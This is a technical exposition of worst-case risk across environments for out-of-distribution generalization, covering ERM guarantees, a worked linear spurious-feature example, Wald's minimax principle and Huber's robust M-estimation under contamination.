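# Worst-case risk across environments as an objective for out-of-distribution generalization

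## Risk, environments and what an average hides

Out-of-distribution generalization is a predictor's ability to work on data that differs statistically from its training data. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays may be trained on images from a few hospitals and then used at another with different machines and patients. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure performance in such cases. One is worst-case risk, the predictor's largest expected loss across all the conditions it may meet, though averaging the losses is more common.

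### Predictors, losses and environments

A predictor is a function f that takes an input X, such as an image or a patient's measurements, and returns a guess f(X) at an outcome Y. A loss function ℓ measures the error of each guess. For numerical outcomes, the usual choice is the squared error, (Y − f(X))². For classifiers, the loss is often 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. A data distribution P specifies how probable each pair (X, Y) is, and the risk of f under P is its expected loss, the average over infinitely many pairs drawn from P.

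In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik defines the learning problem as choosing, from a given set of functions, the one with the lowest risk. Inputs are drawn independently from a "fixed but unknown" distribution, and outputs are drawn from a conditional distribution given the inputs, which is also fixed and unknown. Out-of-distribution problems arise when either distribution changes.

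An environment, written e, is a condition under which data do follow one fixed distribution, P_e. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) has an early version of this set-up, with an independent sample from each of several experimental conditions. Much else can play the part: Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, mention places, times, measuring circumstances and outside interventions. In the medical application of Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, each patient is an environment. A laboratory instrument records several attributes of every cell in a blood sample, a pathologist marks the cells of one type, and the distribution of cells differs from patient to patient. The risk of f in environment e is then

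R_e(f) = E_e[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E_e is the expectation under P_e.

Terminology varies. Blanchard and colleagues call a distribution a "task" and note that others call it a "domain" or "environment."

The training environments are the few with available data. The target family is the larger collection of all environments in which someone may use the predictor, and it normally includes the training environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes several ways in which environments can differ, including covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation of Y to X does not, and concept shift, where that relation changes. It also warns that a family can be too large, since no predictor can do well across environments whose labels are arbitrary, or too narrow to contain the shift that matters in deployment.

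### Empirical risk minimization and its guarantee

We can't compute a risk exactly because we don't know P. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) replaces the risk with the mean loss on the training data and chooses the predictor that minimizes it. Least squares and maximum likelihood are instances of ERM.

With several training environments, ERM pools their data. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, write the pooled objective as a sum of the risks R_e(f), each weighted by the number of examples from that environment. With 9,900 examples from one hospital and 100 from another, reducing the risk at the first by little more than 0.005 offsets an increase of 0.5 at the second. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, weight every environment equally instead. Either way, the procedure fits a single blended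 distribution, which Zhu and colleagues call the "average" domain.

ERM comes with a guarantee, and it is a strong one. For classifiers, Vapnik's version holds with probability at least 1 − η for every classifier in the chosen set at once:

true error rate < training error rate + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples and h is the VC-dimension, a measure of how rich the set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. For straight-line rules on two inputs, h is 3, so with η = 0.05 the added term is about 0.43 for 100 examples and 0.057 for 10,000. Because the bound holds for all the classifiers at once, it holds for the one that ERM picks after looking at the data.

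The bound holds for any distribution P, provided that the training error and the true error both refer to the same P. It gives no information about the error under a different distribution. In practice, researchers often arrange their data so that this condition holds. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling brings the two distributions together, but it discards the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

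A second way to get a guarantee is to treat the environments themselves as random. In this two-stage model, a source produces an environment, which then produces data. Blanchard and colleagues, who credit the model to Baxter, assume that the training patients and the new patient all come from one such source. ERM (with equal weights) then minimizes an estimate of the average risk over the source. Arjovsky (2019) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that no method does better than ERM on this average asymptotically unless it assumes something more about the source.

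What counts as sample size changes, however. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound for k training environments with m examples each (they use the word "environment" for the source, and "domain" for what it produces). The loss has to lie between 0 and 1 and must not change too abruptly. With confidence 1 − 2δ, the average risk over the source exceeds the average training loss by at most two terms for the richness of the set of predictors plus

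3√[ln(2/δ) / (2mk)] + 3√[ln(2/δ) / (2k)].

More data from each environment shrinks only the first of these square roots. For two environments and δ = 0.05, the part that depends on k alone is about 2.9, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that part to 0.1 takes about 1,660 environments. Upper bounds of this kind are pessimistic, so two environments may still be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) cites theory in which a few training environments are enough if they differ sufficiently from one another. That theory assumes plentiful data within each environment, and the paper works out how much each one needs.

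### Failures behind a good average

Even where the guarantee applies, it concerns an average over environments, and very different predictors can have the same average. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives the example of two classifiers with an average error of 0.25. One is always right in three quarters of the environments and always wrong in the rest, while the other errs a quarter of the time in every environment. If the environments are hospitals, the difference matters to doctors at those where the first classifier is always wrong.

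A milder example comes from real images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 1,800 models that detect whether a chest X-ray shows a medical finding. The models were trained on four collections of images and tested on a fifth, which had 71,433 images from another hospital system. Models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on the new collection, with a correlation of 0.86. Taken alone, that correlation suggests choosing the model that does best on familiar data, because it will tend to do best elsewhere.

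Salaudeen and colleagues then searched the fifth collection for a subset on which the pattern reverses. They found one with 55,000 images, about three quarters of the collection, where the correlation was −0.60. On those images, models that did better in the training environments tended to do worse, but the remaining quarter made the overall correlation positive. Because the search was designed to find a reversal, the subset should not be treated as a typical sample of patients. However, they calculated the final correlation using models that were not used in the search, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The subset also differs somewhat from the full collection in medical content. A label for conditions of the lining of the lungs applies to 68 percent of its images, compared with 61 percent of the full collection.

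The suspected cause is a spurious correlation, a link between an input and the outcome that helps prediction in the training data but does not hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error on these photographs by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

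### A linear example

Arjovsky's thesis contains a version of this difficulty small enough to work through by hand. There are two inputs, X1 and X2, and a numerical outcome Y. X1 has the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the rest follows from

Y = X1 + N

X2 = βY + M,

where N and M are independent noise terms, also standard normal. Only the number β changes between environments, so that an environment is simply a value of β, and the target family consists of all real values. X1 plays the part of the cow and X2 that of the grass. The relation between X1 and Y is the same everywhere, while X2 is a consequence of Y whose scale, and even sign, depends on where one is.

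Take a linear predictor f = aX1 + bX2 and the squared error. Putting the two equations into Y − f gives

Y − f = (1 − a − bβ)X1 + (1 − bβ)N − bM.

X1, N and M are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the cross terms vanish on average when one squares this, and the risk is the sum of the squared coefficients:

R_β(f) = (1 − a − bβ)² + (1 − bβ)² + b².

The predictor f = X1, with a = 1 and b = 0, therefore has risk 1 in every environment. Its only error is the noise N, which X1 cannot predict.

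Now suppose that the training data come from two environments, β = 10 and β = 20, with equal weights and so many examples that sampling error plays no role. The average of β is 15 and the average of β² is 250, which makes the average training risk

(1 − a)² − 30(1 − a)b + 501b² − 30b + 1.

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives 1 − a = 15b. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives 1002b − 30(1 − a) = 30. Substituting the first equation into the second gives 552b = 30, so the ERM solution is b = 5/92, about 0.054, and a = 17/92, about 0.185. The table lists the ERM solution's risk and the coefficients of X1 and N in its error for several values of β.

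| β | 1 − a − bβ | 1 − bβ | Risk of the ERM predictor | Risk of f = X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 11.685 | 11.870 | 277.4 | 1 |
| −10 | 1.359 | 1.543 | 4.231 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 1.668 | 1 |
| 10 (training) | 0.272 | 0.457 | 0.285 | 1 |
| 20 (training) | −0.272 | −0.087 | 0.084 | 1 |
| 30 | −0.815 | −0.630 | 1.065 | 1 |

The ERM predictor does very well in training, with an average risk of 0.185, less than a fifth of what f = X1 achieves. When β is 10, X2 divided by 10 equals Y plus a little noise, so X2 alone predicts Y with a mean squared error of about 0.01, compared with 1 for X1 alone. ERM therefore relies on X2, with a multiplier that suits values of β between 10 and 20. At β = −200, the same multiplier turns X2 into roughly −10.9 times Y, so the prediction has the wrong sign and is about eleven times too large.

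This is not overfitting in the ordinary sense, because the calculation uses the exact distributions and more data from the two training environments would change nothing. The guarantee of ERM holds exactly, since fresh data from the same half-and-half mixture give a mean loss of 0.185. For any nonzero b, the risk grows roughly as 2b²β² when β becomes large in either direction. Every linear predictor with b = 0 has risk (1 − a)² + 1 in all environments, so its worst-case risk is finite. Arjovsky describes f = X1 as the only linear predictor with finite worst-case risk, but strictly speaking it is the best of several.

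Least squares gives X2 a different weight in each training environment, 0.099 when fitted to the first alone and 0.050 when fitted to the second alone. Arjovsky treats this kind of instability as a hint to discard X2, but someone who pools the data and looks only at the average loss won't see it.

Whether the ERM predictor is a bad choice depends on which values of β can occur. Its risk is below 1 for β between about 3.8 and 29.6. If the target family stays within that range, the ERM predictor beats f = X1 in every environment.

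## Maximum risk as a criterion

The worst-case criterion makes the target family part of the objective. For a family 𝓔, the worst-case risk of a predictor f is

R_max(f) = max of R_e(f) over all e in 𝓔,

and the best predictor is the one for which this number is smallest. An infinite family may have no single worst environment. The supremum, the smallest number that no R_e(f) exceeds, then replaces the maximum, and it is infinite if the risks grow without limit. Arjovsky adopts the criterion in his thesis as the simplest quantity he could find that captures most of the problems he had met. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, describe it as the typical way to formulate out-of-distribution generalization.

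A worst-case risk of 0.3 means that the expected loss is at most 0.3 in every environment of the family, and therefore in any mixture of them. This bound holds even for users who do not know which environment they are in. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one classifier has no errors in half of the environments and an error of 0.5 in the rest, while another has an error of 0.3 everywhere. ERM selects the first classifier, and the worst-case criterion selects the second.

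The maximum risk gives no information about environments outside the family. It can also hide failures within an environment, because R_e(f) is an average. A hospital with a low error rate may have a small group of patients whom the program nearly always misdiagnoses. One could instead take the maximum over single inputs, but Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* that learning from observations generally cannot minimize that quantity unless the data contain every possible input with its output. The smallest attainable worst-case risk may also be too large for the predictor to be useful.

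### Wald's minimax principle

The criterion comes from statistics. Arjovsky traces it to Abraham Wald's *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald* (University of St Andrews), a 1939 paper by Wald had already defined risk functions, prior distributions and minimax rules, which have the smallest maximum risk. MacTutor also records a disagreement over how much the principle owes to John von Neumann's 1928 paper. Wald later proved his main results under weaker conditions in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949). His book of the same title (1950) treats minimax rules alongside Bayes rules, which minimize an average risk.

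In Wald's setting, a statistician applies a rule to observations to reach a decision, and the loss depends on the decision and on the unknown distribution of the observations. Because the observations come from that distribution, they provide evidence about it. The out-of-distribution problem differs in that the predictor may be used in an environment other than those that supplied the training data.

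The problem can be read as a game in which the statistician chooses a predictor f, nature chooses an environment e, and the statistician incurs the risk R_e(f). "Nature" stands for whatever determines the environment. A predictor that does well against a hostile choice of environment does at least as well however the environment is chosen, so the guarantee doesn't depend on nature being hostile.

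Nature may also choose at random, according to a prior distribution π over the environments. A statistician who knew π would choose the predictor with the lowest average risk under it. The least favourable prior is the one that makes this lowest average as high as possible. It gives a convenient test of whether a predictor is minimax. An average never exceeds a maximum, so the average risk of f under any prior is at most R_max(f). Suppose that f* has the lowest average risk under some prior π*, and that this average equals f*'s own maximum. Then for every f,

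R_max(f) ≥ average risk of f under π* ≥ average risk of f* under π* = R_max(f*).

No predictor has a smaller worst-case risk than f*, and π* is a least favourable prior.

### The linear example under different target families

As derived earlier, the risk of f = aX1 + bX2 in the linear example is

R_β(f) = (1 − a − bβ)² + (1 − bβ)² + b².

Let the target family consist of all β between −c and c. Reversing the signs of both b and β leaves the risk unchanged, so aX1 + bX2 and aX1 − bX2 have the same worst-case risk. For each β the risk is convex in a and b, so its maximum over β is also convex. Their midpoint, aX1, therefore has a worst-case risk no higher than theirs. With b = 0 the risk is (1 − a)² + 1, which is smallest at a = 1. Hence f = X1 is optimal, with a worst-case risk of 1.

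The predictor with a = 1 and b = 0 is also the only linear predictor that minimises the maximum risk. The maximum is at least the average of the risks at β = c and β = −c, which is (1 − a)² + 1 + (1 + 2c²)b². This average exceeds 1 unless a = 1 and b = 0. In Wald's terms, a prior with half its weight on each end of the interval is least favourable.

The predictor f = X1 is optimal for any family that contains β = 0, whether or not the family is symmetric. When β = 0, X2 is pure noise, so no predictor of any form can have a risk below 1, and f = X1 has a risk of 1 in every environment. The same argument applies when β ranges over all real numbers, in which case every linear predictor that uses X2 has infinite worst-case risk.

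The solution changes if β always lies between 10 and 20. For a fixed predictor, the risk is a convex function of β, so it is largest at one end of the interval. The best predictor for either end does worse at the other, so the optimum has equal risks at both. For b other than 0, the risks are equal when 1 − a = 30b − 1, and their common value is 501b² − 60b + 2. This is smallest at b = 10/167 (about 0.060), which gives a = 34/167 (about 0.204) and a worst-case risk of 34/167. The same calculation works for β between 1 and 20. The table compares the optimal linear predictors with the ERM solution.

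| Target family | Best linear predictor | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of ERM | Worst-case risk of f = X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β from 10 to 20 | 0.204X1 + 0.060X2 | 0.204 | 0.285 | 1 |
| β from 1 to 20 | 0.903X1 + 0.052X2 | 0.903 | 1.476 | 1 |
| β from −20 to 20 | X1 | 1 | 7.98 | 1 |
| all real β | X1 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

All four families contain both training environments, so the training data are the same for each. No amount of data from β = 10 and β = 20 can show whether β is ever negative. The target family is therefore an assumption that must come from knowledge of the application, such as a physical reason why X2 always rises with Y.

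### Maximum or average

The main alternative to the maximum is the average risk under a prior over environments, ∫ R_e(f) P(e) de. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) describes this as the form that existing theory uses. Arjovsky accepts that the average would make perfect sense for anyone who had such a prior. He still uses the maximum because what people know about future environments is often hard to express as a probability distribution, and because the integrals would often be intractable even with a perfect prior.

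The linear example can test both replies. If the prior for β has mean μ and variance v, the lowest average risk comes from

b = μ / (μ² + 2v + 1) and a = 1 − μb.

So the integral is not an obstacle here, because two numbers are enough to compute it. It is harder to compute for a neural network and a prior over hospitals, although someone who can simulate hospitals could approximate the average by sampling.

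The first reply is stronger. Suppose β is −200 with probability 1 percent and otherwise 10 or 20 with equal chances. The best weight on X2 is then 0.011, and the risk at β = −200 is about 17. If the probability is 0.1 percent instead, the best weight is 0.041 and the risk at β = −200 is about 161. Few people could justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other. The maximum risk depends on whether β = −200 can occur, but not on its probability.

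Maximum risk ignores how likely each environment is. This is also a weakness, because an environment that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one. A user who cannot say whether an environment's probability is 1 percent or 0.1 percent still has to decide whether β = −200 belongs in the family. Using the maximum also doesn't avoid priors altogether, since the minimax predictor in these examples minimizes the average risk under the least favourable prior. For a family that contains β = 0, that prior can put all its probability on β = 0, which is an odd belief for a user with good reason to expect values near 15.

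The case for average risk is strongest when environments are random draws. For example, a health service may plan to use a program at hundreds of hospitals that resemble a random sample from the same source as the training hospitals. If losses add up across hospitals, the average risk is the loss the service will incur per hospital. ERM is hard to beat in this case, but Arjovsky objects that the case is rare, because there are usually few training environments and much is known about how they are related. A patient who attends only one of the hospitals may also care more about the maximum risk than the average.

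### Ties on the hardest environment

The maximum depends only on the environment where a predictor does worst. Suppose that two classifiers both have an error rate of 30 percent at a hospital with poor images. At a second hospital, one has an error rate of 5 percent and the other 25 percent. Their worst-case risks are equal, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer the first, although it is clearly better. (A different problem, that a very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, depends on the choice of loss.)

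Arjovsky, crediting earlier work, suggests remedying this by choosing a Pareto-optimal predictor from those with the smallest worst-case risk. A predictor is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Decision theorists call such a rule admissible. If the family is finite, we can find one by picking the minimax predictor with the lowest weighted average risk, with a positive weight on every environment. Any predictor that dominated it would also be minimax and have a lower average, contradicting the choice.

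Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. With β between −20 and 20, f = X1 is the only minimax linear predictor and is therefore Pareto-optimal among linear predictors. Yet at β = 15 its risk is 1, while the ERM predictor's is 0.037. Requiring Pareto optimality breaks ties between predictors with the same maximum risk, but it does not reduce the extra risk a user accepts in easy environments for protection in hard ones. Arjovsky wrote in 2019 that the question of which algorithms find Pareto-optimal predictors was largely unexplored.

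### The goal and the method

Worst-case risk is defined over the target family, but data exist only for the training environments. The obvious substitute is the training maximum, the largest risk over the training environments. Minimizing it is a form of robust optimization. Arjovsky insists on distinguishing this method from the goal of low worst-case risk. Robust optimization was designed to achieve that goal, but other methods may achieve it better.

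In the linear example, minimizing the maximum risk over the training environments β = 10 and β = 20 gives the first predictor in the table, 0.204X1 + 0.060X2. In the problematic environment, β = −200, this predictor has a risk of about 332, compared with 277 for the ERM predictor, which minimizes the average training risk instead.

Arjovsky proves that, under some regularity conditions, a predictor that minimizes the maximum training risk is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks, with nonnegative weights. For convex risks like these, a stationary point is a minimum. Here the weights are 0.67 for β = 10 and 0.33 for β = 20. Any nonnegative weights would give a weighted mean of β between 10 and 20. By the formula for b above, the coefficient on X2 is then positive, so no reweighting of these two environments leads to f = X1.

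Other methods pursue the same goal without taking a maximum over environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) develops Arjovsky's idea of discarding inputs whose least-squares weights are unstable. It searches for a representation of the inputs on which a single final predictor is optimal in every training environment. Solving this exactly is impractical, so a common approximation penalizes the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to a scaling of the final predictor.

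Yoshida and Slavakis find a weakness in the IRM penalty. If the training risks add up to at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how fast the gradient can change. A model that reaches a very low training risk through spurious correlations therefore also has a low penalty in the training environments. IRM has the right goal, but its penalty can fail to detect that a model relies on these correlations.

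Loukas and colleagues pursue a worst-case goal but train by minimizing average loss. They fix the correct label of every input and let the distribution of inputs vary. Their target family contains every distribution whose entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, lies within γ of the uniform distribution's. They prove that if a classifier can reach the same error rate under any training distribution, training on the uniform one gives the best worst-case guarantee. With γ = ln 2, the family includes the uniform distribution over any half of the possible inputs. A classifier with a 1 percent error rate under the uniform distribution over all inputs then has a worst-case error of at most about 30 percent. The proof ignores which solutions a particular model or training procedure favors, and uniform samples are often unavailable, so the result is mainly a guide to rebalancing a data set.

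### How many environments a guarantee needs

If an adversary can choose any target environment, no number of training environments is enough for an absolute guarantee. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, consider diagnostic tools built on data from large hospitals and then used in rural areas. If all the observed populations are identical and the rural one is very different, there is little reason to expect the tools to work there, however many hospitals contributed data.

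They propose a relative guarantee instead. Suppose some classifier in the chosen set has an error of at most α in each of k training environments. The candidates are all the classifiers in the set whose error is at most t in each of these environments, where t is somewhat larger than α. Nothing in the training data shows which candidate will do better in an unknown environment. The guarantee therefore requires the learner to do about as well as the worst candidate in any target environment. This is useful if all the candidates do well there, but otherwise it permits a large error.

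The theorem is about classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to the linear example. Both f = X1 and the ERM predictor keep the training risks within a limit of 1, so a guarantee of this kind at β = −200 cannot be lower than 277.

The bounds in *Rural Readiness* count labelled examples, not environments. For the hardest sets of classifiers with VC-dimension d, the total needed for confidence 1 − δ is, up to logarithmic factors,

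[t / (t − α)²] · k(d + ln(1/δ)).

If the surviving classifiers may exceed the limit in a fraction γ of the training environments, 1/γ replaces k. With 1,000 hospitals and γ = 0.01, this cuts the total by a factor of about ten. The guarantee is weaker, because more classifiers survive and the worst of them may be worse. In the worst case, a labelled sample from the target reduces the total only if it is large enough for the learner to do without the other hospitals.

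A bound on the number of environments requires some link between training and target. Dwork and colleagues assumed in their 2025 paper that both come at random from the same source. They ask for an error of at most τ in all but a small share of environments, which is stricter than a low average but weaker than a low maximum. The number needed depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, D. This is the size of the largest set of environments that classifiers can split in every possible way, with errors above τ in one part and below τ by at least a fixed margin in the other. If some classifier achieves an error sufficiently below τ everywhere, minimizing the training maximum over n environments leaves a share of bad environments of order

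(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

A nearly matching lower bound, proved for a slightly larger family, shows that little improvement is possible in general. Halving the share of bad environments thus takes roughly twice as many training environments. D is at most proportional to the VC-dimension times the logarithm of one over the margin, so sets of classifiers that are learnable in the ordinary sense are also learnable here. Minimizing the maximum training risk works in this setting because random sampling connects the training environments to the target. An adversary could still choose one of the bad environments, however small their share.

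*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also samples environments independently and assumes that predictors generalize within each one. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* examines that assumption. In its bounds, the number of examples needed per environment falls as environments are added, but never below a fixed minimum. The bound on error in new environments also includes a distance between the training and target distributions, which more data cannot reduce. The result concerns an average over the target environments, so it gives no guarantee against an adversary.

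Assumptions about structure can also make the required number of environments finite. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) studies a linear model in which some features' relation to the label changes between environments. It proves that the number of environments IRM needs grows in proportion to the number of these features. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) puts the requirement at one more than the number of changing features, assuming unlimited data from each environment and an exact solution to a difficult optimization problem. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) seeks guarantees from a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of changing features.

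*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves that ERM, or a noisy variant of it, is minimax-optimal in a game where an adversary keeps presenting new test distributions. The adversary builds these by reweighting the distributions of the training groups, either within the range of their mixtures or beyond it. Going beyond that range makes the problem much harder to compute, but does not greatly change the amount of data needed. This does not contradict the results above, because the two settings allow different test distributions. In the linear example, β can take any value, and the ERM predictor's worst-case risk is infinite.

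## How robust statistics limits sensitivity to the distribution

Robust statistics also guards against the worst distribution in a family, but the problem it addresses is in the data already collected. Some measurements may be wrong, or their errors may follow a distribution slightly different from the assumed one. The statistician still wants to estimate a property of the assumed distribution, such as its centre, and an estimator is robust if these faults change its estimate only slightly.

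The statistician George Box introduced the term "robust" in 1953 for procedures that are insensitive to departures from ideal assumptions (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*). In 1960, John Tukey showed that some standard procedures are highly sensitive to such departures. He reasoned that people notice gross departures from the normal distribution, so the practical danger comes from departures they can barely detect (Huber, 2002, *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*).

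A minority of noisier observations can make the sample mean much less precise. Suppose all observations are normal around the same centre, but 90 percent have a standard deviation of 1 and 10 percent have a standard deviation of 3. About two thirds of the noisier observations fall within 3 of the centre, where they look much like the rest. Yet the variance of an observation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the mean needs 80 percent more observations to be as precise as it would be if every standard deviation were 1.

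Loh (2023), in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, lists several difficulties with deleting outliers and averaging what remains. Outliers are hard to recognize without a fairly robust estimate to start from, and several of them can mask one another. Wrongly deleting some points and wrongly keeping others also leaves a sample that is no longer normally distributed.

### Models of contamination

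In 1964 Peter Huber proposed the contamination model

P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εH.

Each observation comes from the assumed distribution P₀ with probability 1 − ε and from an unknown distribution H with probability ε, the share of contamination.

The number of foreign observations is therefore random. In a sample of 100 with ε = 0.05, it averages five, but about 1 percent of samples contain more than ten. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) compares Huber's model with a version that allows at most nε foreign observations among n. Up to constants, a lower bound on the error in Huber's model also applies to that version.

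Huber's model only adds probability from another distribution H. Full-neighbourhood contamination allows any P within a distance ε of P₀, commonly the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This also allows probability to be removed, for instance by cutting off part of the right tail of P₀. In adaptive contamination, an adversary inspects a clean sample and replaces up to εn of its points with any values. The adversary could move the five largest of 100 observations to the far left. No fixed H would do this reliably.

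### Huber's minimax theorem

Huber's 1964 result concerns estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution, where P₀ is normal with variance 1 and an unknown centre, and H is symmetric around the same point. The sample mean is the number T that minimizes Σ(xᵢ − T)². Huber studied estimators that replace the square with another symmetric convex function ρ and minimize Σρ(xᵢ − T), which statisticians call M-estimators. If ψ is the derivative of ρ, then T solves Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, so ψ determines how strongly each observation affects the estimate.

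In a large sample of size n, the variance of T is about V/n, where

V(ψ, P) = E_P[ψ(X)²] / (E_P[ψ′(X)])²

and X is the distance of an observation from the centre. V is the asymptotic variance. In the game that Donoho and Montanari (2015) describe in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, V takes the place of Wald's risk, with ψ as the statistician's choice and H as nature's.

For the mean, ψ(t) = t and V = (1 − ε) + εE_H[X²], which grows without limit as H spreads out. But if ψ stays between −k and k, H adds at most εk² to the numerator of V, no matter how far away its observations lie.

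To find the best ψ, suppose first that the statistician knows P and its density f. No M-estimator then has an asymptotic variance below 1/I(P), where

I(P) = ∫ f′(x)² / f(x) dx

is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data from P reveal its centre. The choice ψ = −f′/f, which gives the maximum likelihood estimator, attains this limit. Against a statistician who always responds optimally, the most damaging P is therefore the one with the smallest Fisher information. Huber found that this distribution, P*, has the density

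f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k,

where φ is the standard normal density. P* is normal in the centre and has exponential tails. Its total probability must be 1, which ties the threshold k to ε:

2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k = 1/(1 − ε),

where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below k. The more contamination, the lower the threshold.

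The optimal response to P* is ψ₀ = −f₀′/f₀, which equals t between −k and k and stays at −k or k outside that range. Integrating it gives the Huber loss:

ρ₀(t) = t²/2 for |t| ≤ k,

ρ₀(t) = k|t| − k²/2 for |t| > k.

The last step is to show that no other H gives ψ₀ a larger V. Between −k and k, f₀ is exactly (1 − ε)φ, so all the contamination in P* lies outside that interval, where ψ₀² takes its largest value, k², and ψ₀′ takes its smallest, 0. No other H can raise the numerator of V or lower its denominator. P* is therefore the worst case for ψ₀ and, as with Wald's least favourable prior, it follows that no other ψ has a smaller maximum V. The pair (ψ₀, P*) is a saddle point, since changing ψ alone cannot lower V and changing H alone cannot raise it. Loh gives a more general theorem for any smooth symmetric P₀ whose log-density is concave.

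The worst case has exponential tails rather than heavier ones because observations very far out are easy to recognize and discount, while those at a moderate distance are harder to tell from the normal part.

Five numbers are enough to show how the estimator behaves. For −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the mean, the median and the Huber estimate with k = 1.4 are all 0. If someone records the last value as 50, the mean jumps to 9.8 and the median stays at 0. For the Huber estimate, the first four observations contribute −1 − 4T to the sum and the fifth contributes only 1.4, so T = 0.1. It would still be 0.1 if the wrong value were 5,000. (Distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the largest risk over a set of distributions, can instead give outliers more weight.)

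*Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) uses the same kind of least favourable density for a different task, estimating a mean θ from one observation X with normal noise of variance 1. A prior for θ improves the estimate if it is right, but it may be partly wrong. The paper's estimate is X plus the slope, at X, of the logarithm of the least favourable density. This correction is at most k in absolute value, and the expected squared error is at most 1 + k² for every θ, compared with 1 for X alone.

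### What protection costs

If the data really are normal, the sample mean has the smallest possible asymptotic variance, 1, and any other estimator pays something for its protection. *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026) gives the Huber estimator's variance in this case as

G(k) = [1 − 2kφ(k) + 2(k² − 1)Φ(−k)] / [1 − 2Φ(−k)]².

It falls from π/2, the value for the median, towards 1 as k grows from zero. The table combines this formula with Huber's equation for k. For the median, the largest V that symmetric contamination can cause is π/[2(1 − ε)²].

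| ε | Threshold k | Largest V, Huber | Largest V, median | V on clean normal data, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.945 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 1.399 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 1.140 | 1.49 | 1.94 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.862 | 2.05 | 2.45 | 1.14 |

Protecting against 5 percent contamination thus reduces precision about as much as losing 4 or 5 of every 100 observations. Using the median reduces it about as much as losing 36. According to Huber, Tukey thought that efficiencies between 90 and 100 percent were nearly the same to a user, although people who design estimators should care about an extra half percent.

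The theorem assumes that ε is known, which it rarely is, but a wrong guess increases the largest V only slightly. If the statistician prepares for 5 percent and the true share is 20 percent, the largest V is 2.18, compared with 2.05 for a correct guess. Preparing for 20 percent when the true share is 5 percent gives 1.31 instead of 1.26. A more practical difficulty is that the threshold must scale with the standard deviation of P₀, which the statistician usually has to estimate from the same contaminated data.

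In this theorem, "insensitive" means only that the large-sample variance of the estimate stays below a fixed limit for every symmetric H. The estimate still follows the centre of P₀, and if every observation increases by 10, so does the estimate.

### Bias from one-sided errors

Real errors are often asymmetric. If a faulty instrument always reads too high, the estimate converges to a wrong value, and more data do not correct it. The median's asymptotic bias b is greatest when all of H lies far out on one side. It then solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives b ≈ 0.066 for ε = 0.05.

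No estimator that shifts along with the data can guarantee a smaller bias. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows that contamination can make two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). When ε = 0.05, normal distributions centred at −0.066 and 0.066 are exactly ε/(1 − ε) apart, so with suitable contamination both produce the same P. Any estimate from P is therefore wrong by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases.

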